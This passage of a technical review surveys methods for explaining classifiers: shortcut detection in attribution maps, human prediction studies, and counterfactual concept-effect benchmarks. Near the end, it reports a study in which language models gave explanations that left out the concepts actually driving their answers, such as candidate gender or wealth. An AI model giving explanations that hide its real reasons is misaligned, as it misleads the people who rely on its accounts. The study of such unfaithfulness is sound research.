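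attribution share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in R / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels,

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i.

No method consistently came close to a share of 1. The best, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, put an average of 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would put 40%. Its share rose consistently with the network's accuracy and the artefact's visibility only when the artefact was a watermark. The maps did not reliably track blur and brightness, which change how a whole area looks instead of adding an object with an outline. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers most need an explanation for the less visible artefacts.

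The maps also marked the watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. A network can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing, but LIME can only hide parts of an image, so it cannot test the effect of adding a watermark. RISE, occlusion and the other methods that hide parts of an image share this limitation.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on the real model. The developer trains other models that are certain to use a known feature, and checks whether the method highlights it. The developer doesn't need to know the real shortcut, but has to guess what kind of artefact it might be. If the method misses a deliberately added blur, for example, it gives little reassurance that the real model doesn't rely on blur.

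### Evidence that people cannot see

In a reply to the 2022 results, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted artefact and 100 on clean images, each from different starting weights.
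2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to recognise which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the other 60 networks.

The score is the share of explanations that the classifier assigns to the correct group, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In theory, the classifier's loss could be used to estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two groups of explanations are, because the lowest possible loss, in bits, is 1 minus that divergence. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because in practice the classifiers were usually not good enough for this estimate to hold.

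The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefact was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. Integrated Gradients produced the heatmaps, and a method called CME extracted concepts from the activations.

| Images and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
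| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Heatmaps and influential training images worked best, and extracted concepts came last in five of the six cases. On 3dshapes, the classifier recognised faulty networks almost perfectly even from heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut in those maps. On dSprites, the accuracy for such images was only 0.59 to 0.69.

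They also criticise the 2022 measures. In an experiment with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-shortcut measure, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. Their own score separated the two clearly, with 0.512 for noise and 0.823 for perfect heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that the similarity between two images of random noise is close to 0, so the known-shortcut measure may depend heavily on details such as how the maps are scaled.

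The reply shows that the explanations contain the evidence, but a developer could not easily use it. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artefact, on networks that they knew relied on it. To use this on a pneumonia detector, a developer would have to guess the shortcut, plant it, and train 200 networks. A developer with such a specific guess could far more easily add the artefact to some images and compute the spurious score. The experiments also don't answer the question for gradient-free methods, because they used Integrated Gradients, which relies on gradients.

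### OSCAR: the attribute is known, but not the region

A developer may suspect that a network uses a patient's sex but not know which parts of a radiograph reveal it. People often cannot see such cues, so inspecting heatmaps one by one is unlikely to help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) introduced OSCAR, which tests for the shortcut across a whole dataset. It compares the audited network with two others: a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex.

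OSCAR computes a heatmap of every test image for each network, using Grad-CAM by default. It divides the maps into regions, ranks the regions within each image by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per network. If the audited network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor more than the baseline can explain. The partial correlation measures this:

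ρ = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)],

where A is the audited network, S the sex predictor, B the baseline, and r the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Suppose r_AB is 0.8 and r_SB is 0.6. If r_AS is 0.48, the baseline explains all of it and ρ is 0. If r_AS is 0.72, ρ is 0.5. To test for significance, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recomputes the correlation. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys this pattern, so the test may overstate the significance.

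Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs from data in which nearly all the positive radiographs were of women and nearly all the negative ones were of men. OSCAR's partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added counterexamples to the training data. A linear classifier predicted sex from the activations of a ResNet-50 about equally well whether the ResNet-50 had been trained on skewed or balanced data (AUC 0.924 against 0.909). A network can represent a concept without relying on it, and OSCAR could distinguish representation from reliance but the linear classifier could not.

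Two networks can still respond to the same region for different reasons, so a high correlation is not proof. Achara and colleagues obtained causal evidence by suppressing the flagged regions inside the network and amplifying those relevant to the task. In a ResNet-50 that recognises hair colour, this raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 21% to 75%, while the same intervention with shuffled regions had almost no effect on average. For the radiographs, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose only from 26% to 30%.

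To use OSCAR, a developer must name the suspected attribute, have a label for it on every training image, and have enough balanced data for the baseline. The images must also be roughly aligned, but the developer does not need to know where the cue is or what it looks like. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each radiograph came from, so a developer in their position could have used OSCAR with the hospital as the attribute without having noticed the metal token.

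Averaging over a dataset can hide a shortcut that occurs in only some of the images. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), therefore computes the comparison for each image and clusters the results. The clusters have different error rates, so a developer can inspect the worst ones first, but the method still requires a known attribute.

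### Counterfactual Modality Attribution: unusual predictions

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), which removes the need to name an attribute. CMA is for models that classify an image together with a text, such as a radiograph and its report. It searches for predictions that depend on the image or the text to an unusual degree, and requires the model's class scores but no gradients.

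For each input, generative models propose edits to the image and the text until the prediction changes. CMA then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited parts. Let v be the log-odds of the original prediction. In this example, the prediction depends mainly on the image:

| Image | Text | v |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 |
| Original | Edited | 2.5 |
| Edited | Original | −1.5 |
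| Edited | Edited | −2 |

Restoring only the image raises v from −2 to 2.5, an image effect of 4.5. Restoring only the text raises it by 0.5. These two effects add up to the full rise from −2 to 3 when both are restored, so the interaction is 0. CMA compares the three effects with those for a reference set of other inputs and flags the prediction if the effects are unusual.

Hasić and colleagues planted a corner marker or a "Site:" line in a dataset of handwritten digits with text, and a hospital marker in a dataset of chest radiographs with reports. At a threshold of 0.10, CMA flagged every case in which the model had relied on an image shortcut and 73.8% of those in which it had relied on the text shortcut, with no false alarms. The edits also located the hospital marker accurately, and removing it changed the prediction from abnormal to normal. CMA can therefore point to a possible shortcut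 and provide a first test of whether it affects the model's behaviour.

Each group had only 10 to 15 inputs. If the true false-alarm rate on radiographs were 25%, ten clean inputs would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time. InterSHAP, an earlier method, separated shortcut cases from clean ones almost as well as CMA did, so CMA's main advantage is that it locates the shortcut.

CMA can flag a shortcut without the user knowing what it is, but the shortcut must be rare. The planted shortcuts appeared in 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the radiographs, and each reference set contained only four examples of each. If a model relies on a shortcut for most inputs, that reliance is normal for the model, and CMA will not flag it. This applies to the pneumonia detector of Zech and colleagues, because every radiograph carried the signature of the hospital it came from. CMA could also miss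 an image shortcut in a model that bases most of its predictions on the image.

### Automatic suspicions

For text classifiers, a language model can suggest possible shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asked it to find surface patterns and write a short program to detect each one. They kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier used a pattern, they had a language model remove the pattern from the text while preserving the meaning, then measured the change in the classifier's prediction.

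UNMASK was applied to classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. Both were trained on the same data, so correlations in the data alone could not have revealed this difference. The user did not have to name any pattern in advance. However, UNMASK's main discoveries were biases that researchers had described years earlier, such as treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The language model that UNMASK uses may have learned of them from the published research, so a shortcut that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

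Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have other models describe each segment in words, and use a language model to find descriptions that recur. In one case, this revealed that a classifier used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to judge whether relying on such a concept is a shortcut. Laughter and applause occur together at real performances, so the answer depends on where the classifier will be used.

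## Do explanations help people predict a model?

A prediction test measures what people have learned about a model. They study some of its predictions, with or without explanations, and then guess its output on new inputs. Someone who has worked out that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves should expect it to call a husky in the snow a wolf. The blinded study of a dog-breed classifier instead had people rate whether they would deploy the model, which measures their opinion of it.

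### How the test works

Colin and colleagues developed a version of this test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), and later studies have reused it. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes the experiment in detail. Each participant went through three rounds. In a round, they studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, an explanation of each one. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. The utility of an explanation method is

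utility = average accuracy of people trained with explanations / average accuracy of people trained without them,

so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

Participants did not see explanations while they guessed, because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a heatmap were always red for wolves and blue for huskies, people could predict the model's output perfectly without learning how it decides. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people did see the explanations while they guessed a text classifier's output. They were right 98.3% of the time on one task when shown the paper's own concepts, but some of this accuracy may come from reading the answer off the explanation.

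### Heatmaps and concepts on three tasks

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed 723 of them after screening, about 30 for each condition in each task. The tasks represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- Huskies and wolves: the model used the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- Leaves: the model distinguished two plant families that a layperson cannot tell apart by leaf shape, and participants had to learn its strategy.
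- Foxes: a ResNet-50 confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to understand its mistakes.

For the animals, the model was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who just named the animal would predict the model correctly only half the time. Without explanations, people predicted the model correctly 62% of the time for huskies and wolves, 75% for leaves and 60% for foxes. The control condition used a map that marks conspicuous parts of the picture without using the model. Fel and others later ran the same test on two concept methods, ACE and their own CRAFT.

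| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
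| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heatmaps helped people find the background bias. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation, and Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%. For the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced significant gains. No heatmap helped with the foxes. Occlusion, the only gradient-free heatmap tested, was useful for one of the three tasks.

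People did worse with the uninformative map than with no map on two of the tasks. The differences are small for groups of 30, but they are a reason to include an uninformative map as a control. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a heatmap helps because of its content or because it makes people look more carefully.

Faithfulness scores did not predict which heatmaps would help. Fel compared utility with the deletion score and found a weak relationship in which heatmaps that scored as more faithful were, if anything, less useful. He suggests that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions the model uses but not which features it detects there. Both species have ears and a snout, so highlighting the ears does not explain the choice between them. Heatmaps were also less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation.

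CRAFT was designed to supply the missing information. For huskies and wolves, people who saw its concepts predicted the model with an average accuracy of 94%, better than with any heatmap. For the leaves, CRAFT was barely ahead of the best heatmaps. For the foxes, where it should have helped most if Fel's explanation is right, people who saw its concepts were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no explanation. The concepts may have been too coarse to separate the two species, or something else may make the model's mistakes hard to predict.

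### A second group gets a different result for CRAFT

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 465 people, using otters and beavers instead of leaves. They compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, which selects a few features in the network's last layer that are enough to reproduce a prediction. The method then blurs parts of the image to find a region each feature depends on.

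| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's score for huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 in the first study, where it was the most useful explanation, to 0.89 in the second, where it was slightly worse than no explanation. The studies recruited people from different websites and used different images. The difficulty of the tasks also differed: people without explanations predicted the fox classifier correctly 60% of the time in the first study and 86% in the second. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop, but a developer cannot rely on a benefit that another group did not reproduce. In both studies, the researchers' own method ranked first. VisionLogic's gain over no explanation was significant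 only for huskies and wolves, and it too failed to help people predict the fox classifier.

### How correct does a heatmap have to be?

The heatmaps in these studies differed in sharpness and complexity as well as in faithfulness, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how correct the heatmap was. The 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short section contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the right section. Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region to overlap the true section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.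 In both parts they saw the heatmap, which marked a section but didn't show which class the AI had chosen.

| Overlap with the true section | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heatmap that was 30% off was almost useless, and making it worse had no further measurable effect. The difference between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive. These results are compatible with Fel's, because large errors in a heatmap can matter even if small differences in a faithfulness score do not. The deletion score also measures correctness only indirectly.

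Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some participants, while others stayed near chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so a person with a good prediction score may still be unable to tell a colleague what to test or repair. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so the ratings could not replace the prediction test.

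### Letting people correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues showed that correcting the concepts in a concept bottleneck model raises its accuracy, but they used simulated experts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with real experts in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model suggested a diagnosis and gave scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could adjust each concept with a slider, and half of them also saw heatmaps.

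In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. A model that read the cards suggested moves in all but the first game. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's hand. The model was 99% accurate for some participants and 81% accurate for others. Within each group, some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts, with or without heatmaps.

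Many people never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 experts did, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had access to them. About half of the experts' changes were corrections, in which they moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The rest looked like experiments to see how the model would respond. Experts with heatmaps made only 11 changes, while those without made 82. Use generally declined as people became familiar with the model, but Blackjack players still made about two changes per decision when the model had predicted a concept incorrectly. This suggests that they had learned to use the sliders mainly for correcting mistakes, and that boredom alone did not explain the decline.

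The corrections did not have the effect the simulations had predicted. They often made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's final answer usually got no better and sometimes got worse. The exception was the less accurate Blackjack model, whose answers improved or stayed the same. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weigh concepts differently from people. Leakage could also explain the result. Some of the changes were also experiments not meant to improve the answer.

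Seeing the model's concepts helped players somewhat. Blackjack players chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw the accurate model's suggestions and concepts, compared with 84.6% when they saw only its suggestions. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further. Among players without heatmaps who had the less accurate model, those who used the sliders did better than those who didn't (84.3% compared with 75.7%). But players decided for themselves whether to use the sliders, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

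Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people gave the same answer as the model. On the 88 images where experts did not use the sliders, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. On the 32 images where they used a slider, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues infer that the sliders helped experts trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But experts may have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer, and those who used them were about as accurate in their diagnoses (78.6%) as those who did not (78.0%).

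In the Blackjack study, Furby and colleagues found the opposite, that interventions increased agreement, and they warn of over-trust. The evidence for an increase is thin. They report 87% agreement with interventions and 77% without, but the 87% counts a match with any answer the model gave while the player moved the sliders. Agreement with the model's first answer was 77% in both cases. With interventions, agreement with its last answer was 83%, which is four more decisions out of 60. Comparing the two models gives a clearer warning, since players followed the more accurate one 80% of the time and the other 75%, although the models' accuracy differed by almost 18 percentage points.

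### Recognising and naming concepts

Many studies of concept methods address an easier question, whether people can tell what a concept is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from attributes proposed by a language model, such as "yellow beak", finds each one in the images with a segmentation model, and builds a CAV from the segments. Fifty-eight participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues measured the consistency of the descriptions by the cosine similarity of their word vectors.

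| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts recognised | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure, including the last, where a low value means people could tell the concepts apart. People said they recognised most of MCD's concepts but matched only a third of them correctly, so one measure is not enough.

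ConEx starts with words and discards concepts that are rare or cover too little of the object. The remaining concepts are easy to name, which gives ConEx an advantage here, but they are poorly suited to finding shortcuts. For example, snow behind a husky covers hardly any of the dog, so ConEx would probably discard it even if the language model proposed it. The study also did not test whether people could predict the classifier's output, so it cannot show that they understood the classifier better.

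CRAFT's concepts are fairly recognisable, yet they made people worse at predicting the fox classifier. In a separate test of whether people could recognise the concepts, participants saw five image crops and looked for the one that belonged to a different concept of the same class. Experts in machine learning found it 70% of the time and other participants 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

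### Choosing the test images

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) instead uses language models to predict a classifier's outputs from concept explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeated and extended this approach and found that the language models can predict the outputs without relying on the explanations. A capable language model can often work out the right label from the input itself, and an accurate classifier will usually give the same label, so the language model's score is weak evidence of how useful the explanation is.

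People can predict a model's outputs correctly while misunderstanding how it works. If a pneumonia detector relies on a hospital tag and most of the tagged patients are ill, a radiologist who wrongly believes it uses the lungs will still predict most of its outputs. The husky task avoided this problem by including as many wrong predictions as right ones. A developer who wants to know whether an explanation has revealed a shortcut should test people on images where the shortcut and the real evidence point to different diagnoses, such as healthy lungs with the tag and diseased lungs without it.

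## Changing one concept at a time

A developer can also test a model directly, without asking people to predict its output, by using images in which a shortcut and the real evidence point to different answers. The developer changes one concept, keeps everything else the same, and records the effect on the output. This can show whether the network uses the concept, which scores computed from activations leave open because a network can represent a concept, such as a patient's sex, without using it.

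Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the difference in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, using a network trained to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the high score, which fits Nicolson and colleagues' later finding that the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were entangled.

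### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ],

where f(X) is the model's output on input X and E is the average over inputs. The word "do" means that somebody sets the concept to a value, instead of selecting inputs that already have it. For a single input x, the individual effect is

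ICaCE = f(x with C changed to c′) − f(x).

Suppose a model sorts job applicants into three classes. A developer takes one CV, changes the stated experience from 4 years to 15, and leaves every other word alone:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV with 4 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Same CV with 15 years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Individual effect | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

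If the same change has an effect of (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) on a second CV, the average effect across the two CVs is (−0.2, 0, +0.2). The average for "potential hire" is 0, even though the change made that outcome more likely for one applicant and less likely for the other.

Comparing existing CVs could give a different answer. People with 15 years of experience are also older and may have more qualifications, so their average probability of "recommended" might be 0.4 higher than that of people with 4 years, although experience itself adds only 0.2.

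The definition assumes that someone can change the concept and nothing else. This is easy for a coloured bar but hard for a photograph of a doctor, where changing the doctor's sex should leave the clothes and posture as they were.

### CEBaB: reviews edited by hand

For text, people can make the changes. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had online workers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise), which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. The individual effect is the difference in a classifier's output between two versions of a review, and an explanation method's error is the distance between its estimate and this effect.

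A simple baseline matched or beat nearly every other method. It takes another real review with the ratings that the edited review should have, and compares the classifier's output on that review with its output on the original. TCAV and ConceptSHAP both did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because they did not receive the direction of the change. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) then reported excellent results from having a language model edit the text, though this requires running the language model for every explanation.

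### LIBERTy: texts generated from a causal graph

A person who edits a review guesses what the writer would have written otherwise. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guess by generating the texts themselves from a causal graph, which specifies which concepts influence which. In their graph for CVs, gender, race and age influence education. Age and education influence work experience. Education, experience, volunteering and certificates determine the applicant's quality. Each concept has an equation, for example

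experience = round(0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise),

limited to the values 0, 1 and 2. They produce a text and its counterfactual as follows:

1. Draw the random noise and compute every concept in the order of the graph.
2. Draw a persona, with details such as the applicant's motives, and a template outlined from a real text.
3. Have GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write the text from the concepts, persona and template, with no randomness in its choice of words.
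4. Change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the same persona and template.

For example, an applicant in age group 1 with a bachelor's degree (education 1) and a noise term of 0.2 has an experience value of round(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1, or 6–10 years. Changing the degree to a doctorate (education 3) raises this value to round(0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 2, or 11–25 years, so the new CV differs in both education and experience.

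Besides the CVs, the texts are interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse experiences violence at work, and posts to a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the forum posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the true disease. Each of the three test sets contains 932 to 1,317 pairs of texts, and each text is a little over 300 words long. Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models: DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which they trained on the generated texts, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted.

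They score explanations with two measures. The error distance averages three distances between the estimated and the actual effect: the cosine distance, which compares direction, the difference in length, and the straight-line distance. If a method estimates the effect of experience in the CV example as (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) and the actual effect is (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), the three distances are 0.02, 0.13 and 0.14, and the error distance is about 0.10.

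Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks two changes correctly. Suppose changing the applicant's gender has an actual effect of (0, −0.05, +0.05). Subtracting this from the effect of experience gives (−0.3, +0.15, +0.15). If the method's estimates of the two effects differ by (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1), two of the three signs agree and the score is 0.67. Random signs would agree about half the time.

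| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
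| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching works like the baseline in CEBaB. To estimate the effect of 15 years' experience, it finds the three most similar CVs that already list 15 years and compares the model's outputs on them with its output on the original CV. Matching methods differ in how they measure similarity. The best one uses a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, so two texts count as similar if they share features that matter for that prediction.

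That advantage depends on which model is being explained. The error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa trained on the task, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, matching on concept probabilities was nearly as good, with an error of 0.52. A developer who wants to explain a large commercial model should expect results like those for GPT-4o.

The figures for erasure cover only the forum posts and the three trained models, because Toker and colleagues could define the absence of a symptom but not the absence of a gender. On those same cases, the language model's edits averaged 0.59 and 0.47, so erasure was slightly worse on both measures. The erasure method was LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while leaving nothing from which a linear classifier could detect the concept. If headaches usually accompany sensitivity to light, LEACE must also remove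 the part of light sensitivity that predicts headaches. The counterfactual text changes only the headache, and this difference may explain some of the error.

Toker and colleagues also tested how well ConceptSHAP, using vectors learned as in TCAV, ranks concepts over a whole dataset. It put 33–45% of concept pairs in the right order, which is worse than guessing, while the best matching method got 78–88% right.

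### Why edits by a language model had looked better

People wrote CEBaB's reference texts by making small edits, and a language model asked to edit a review does much the same. Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB measured how well models imitate human editing. In LIBERTy, changing one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it, and the language model doing the editing (Gemini 1.5 Pro) has to predict how they change.

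The prompt was not the main problem, because none of the four versions that Toker and colleagues tried on the CVs would have closed the gap with matching. They used the version that named which concepts to keep and which might change. They call it the best, but in their results a prompt that listed all the concepts did slightly better (0.54 and 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.54). Matching with the trained encoder averaged 0.28 and 0.79 for the same three models.

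But LIBERTy may favour matching, just as CEBaB favoured edits, because the texts that matching searches come from the same generator as the reference texts, while Gemini's edits do not. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In one of LIBERTy's nurse interviews, changing the nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in the graph. The resulting effect therefore includes the model's response to the new department. To test whether the model reacts to the nurse's gender itself, a developer needs an edit that keeps the department the same.

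### What synthetic texts cannot show

The causal graphs are plausible simplifications, so effect sizes in LIBERTy do not estimate discrimination in real hiring. Toker and colleagues point out that this does not matter for comparing explanation methods, since an explanation should describe the model whether or not the model has learned something true. It matters more whether GPT-4o expresses concepts as people would. Thirteen annotators judged the texts fluent and coherent, and found 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Some intended changes to a CV may therefore be missing from its text.

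GPT-4o also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. In a sample pair of CVs, the only concept that differs is the applicant's socioeconomic background, which goes from low to medium, but only the second CV mentions leading teams. Toker and colleagues count the model's response to this addition as part of the effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts. But a developer who wants to know how a screening model treats people from poor families should treat that response as an error in the estimate.

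The counterfactuals can also measure how sensitive a model is to each concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. On the CVs, GPT-4o responded much more to experience (0.73) than to race (0.42) or gender (0.21). Toker and colleagues suggest that its developer trained it to disregard demographic details. The nurse interviews do not fit this explanation well, since changing race there moved GPT-4o's prediction by 0.72, more than it moved any other model's.

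### Walk the Talk: the concepts a model names and the ones it uses

Changing a concept can also test the written explanations that language models give for their answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited the candidates' age, skills and character. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the candidate who was now the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

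To measure this systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test. A concept's causal effect is how much the answers differ before and after the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Its implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between causal and implied effects across concepts, so a perfect score is 1. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, they fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

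They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced all three. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man checks an oven, a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model is asked who is incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous.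 The mention of wealth had evidently triggered a safety behaviour that the explanations left out. On a medical question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did, but Claude never mentioned it.

A model's explanations can have a high correlation and still leave out something important. On the question about the two men, GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.72. It always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.37, but almost never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

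The method depends on GPT-4o's edits, which sometimes contain errors, and it can fail when concepts are correlated. If a question states that a patient is a woman and that she is pregnant, the model can still infer her sex from the pregnancy after the first statement is removed. The measured effect of the patient's sex would then be close to zero even if the model relied on it. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together.

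### Erasing sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for such combinations in image classifiers. They look for two kinds of set:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others.
- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction.

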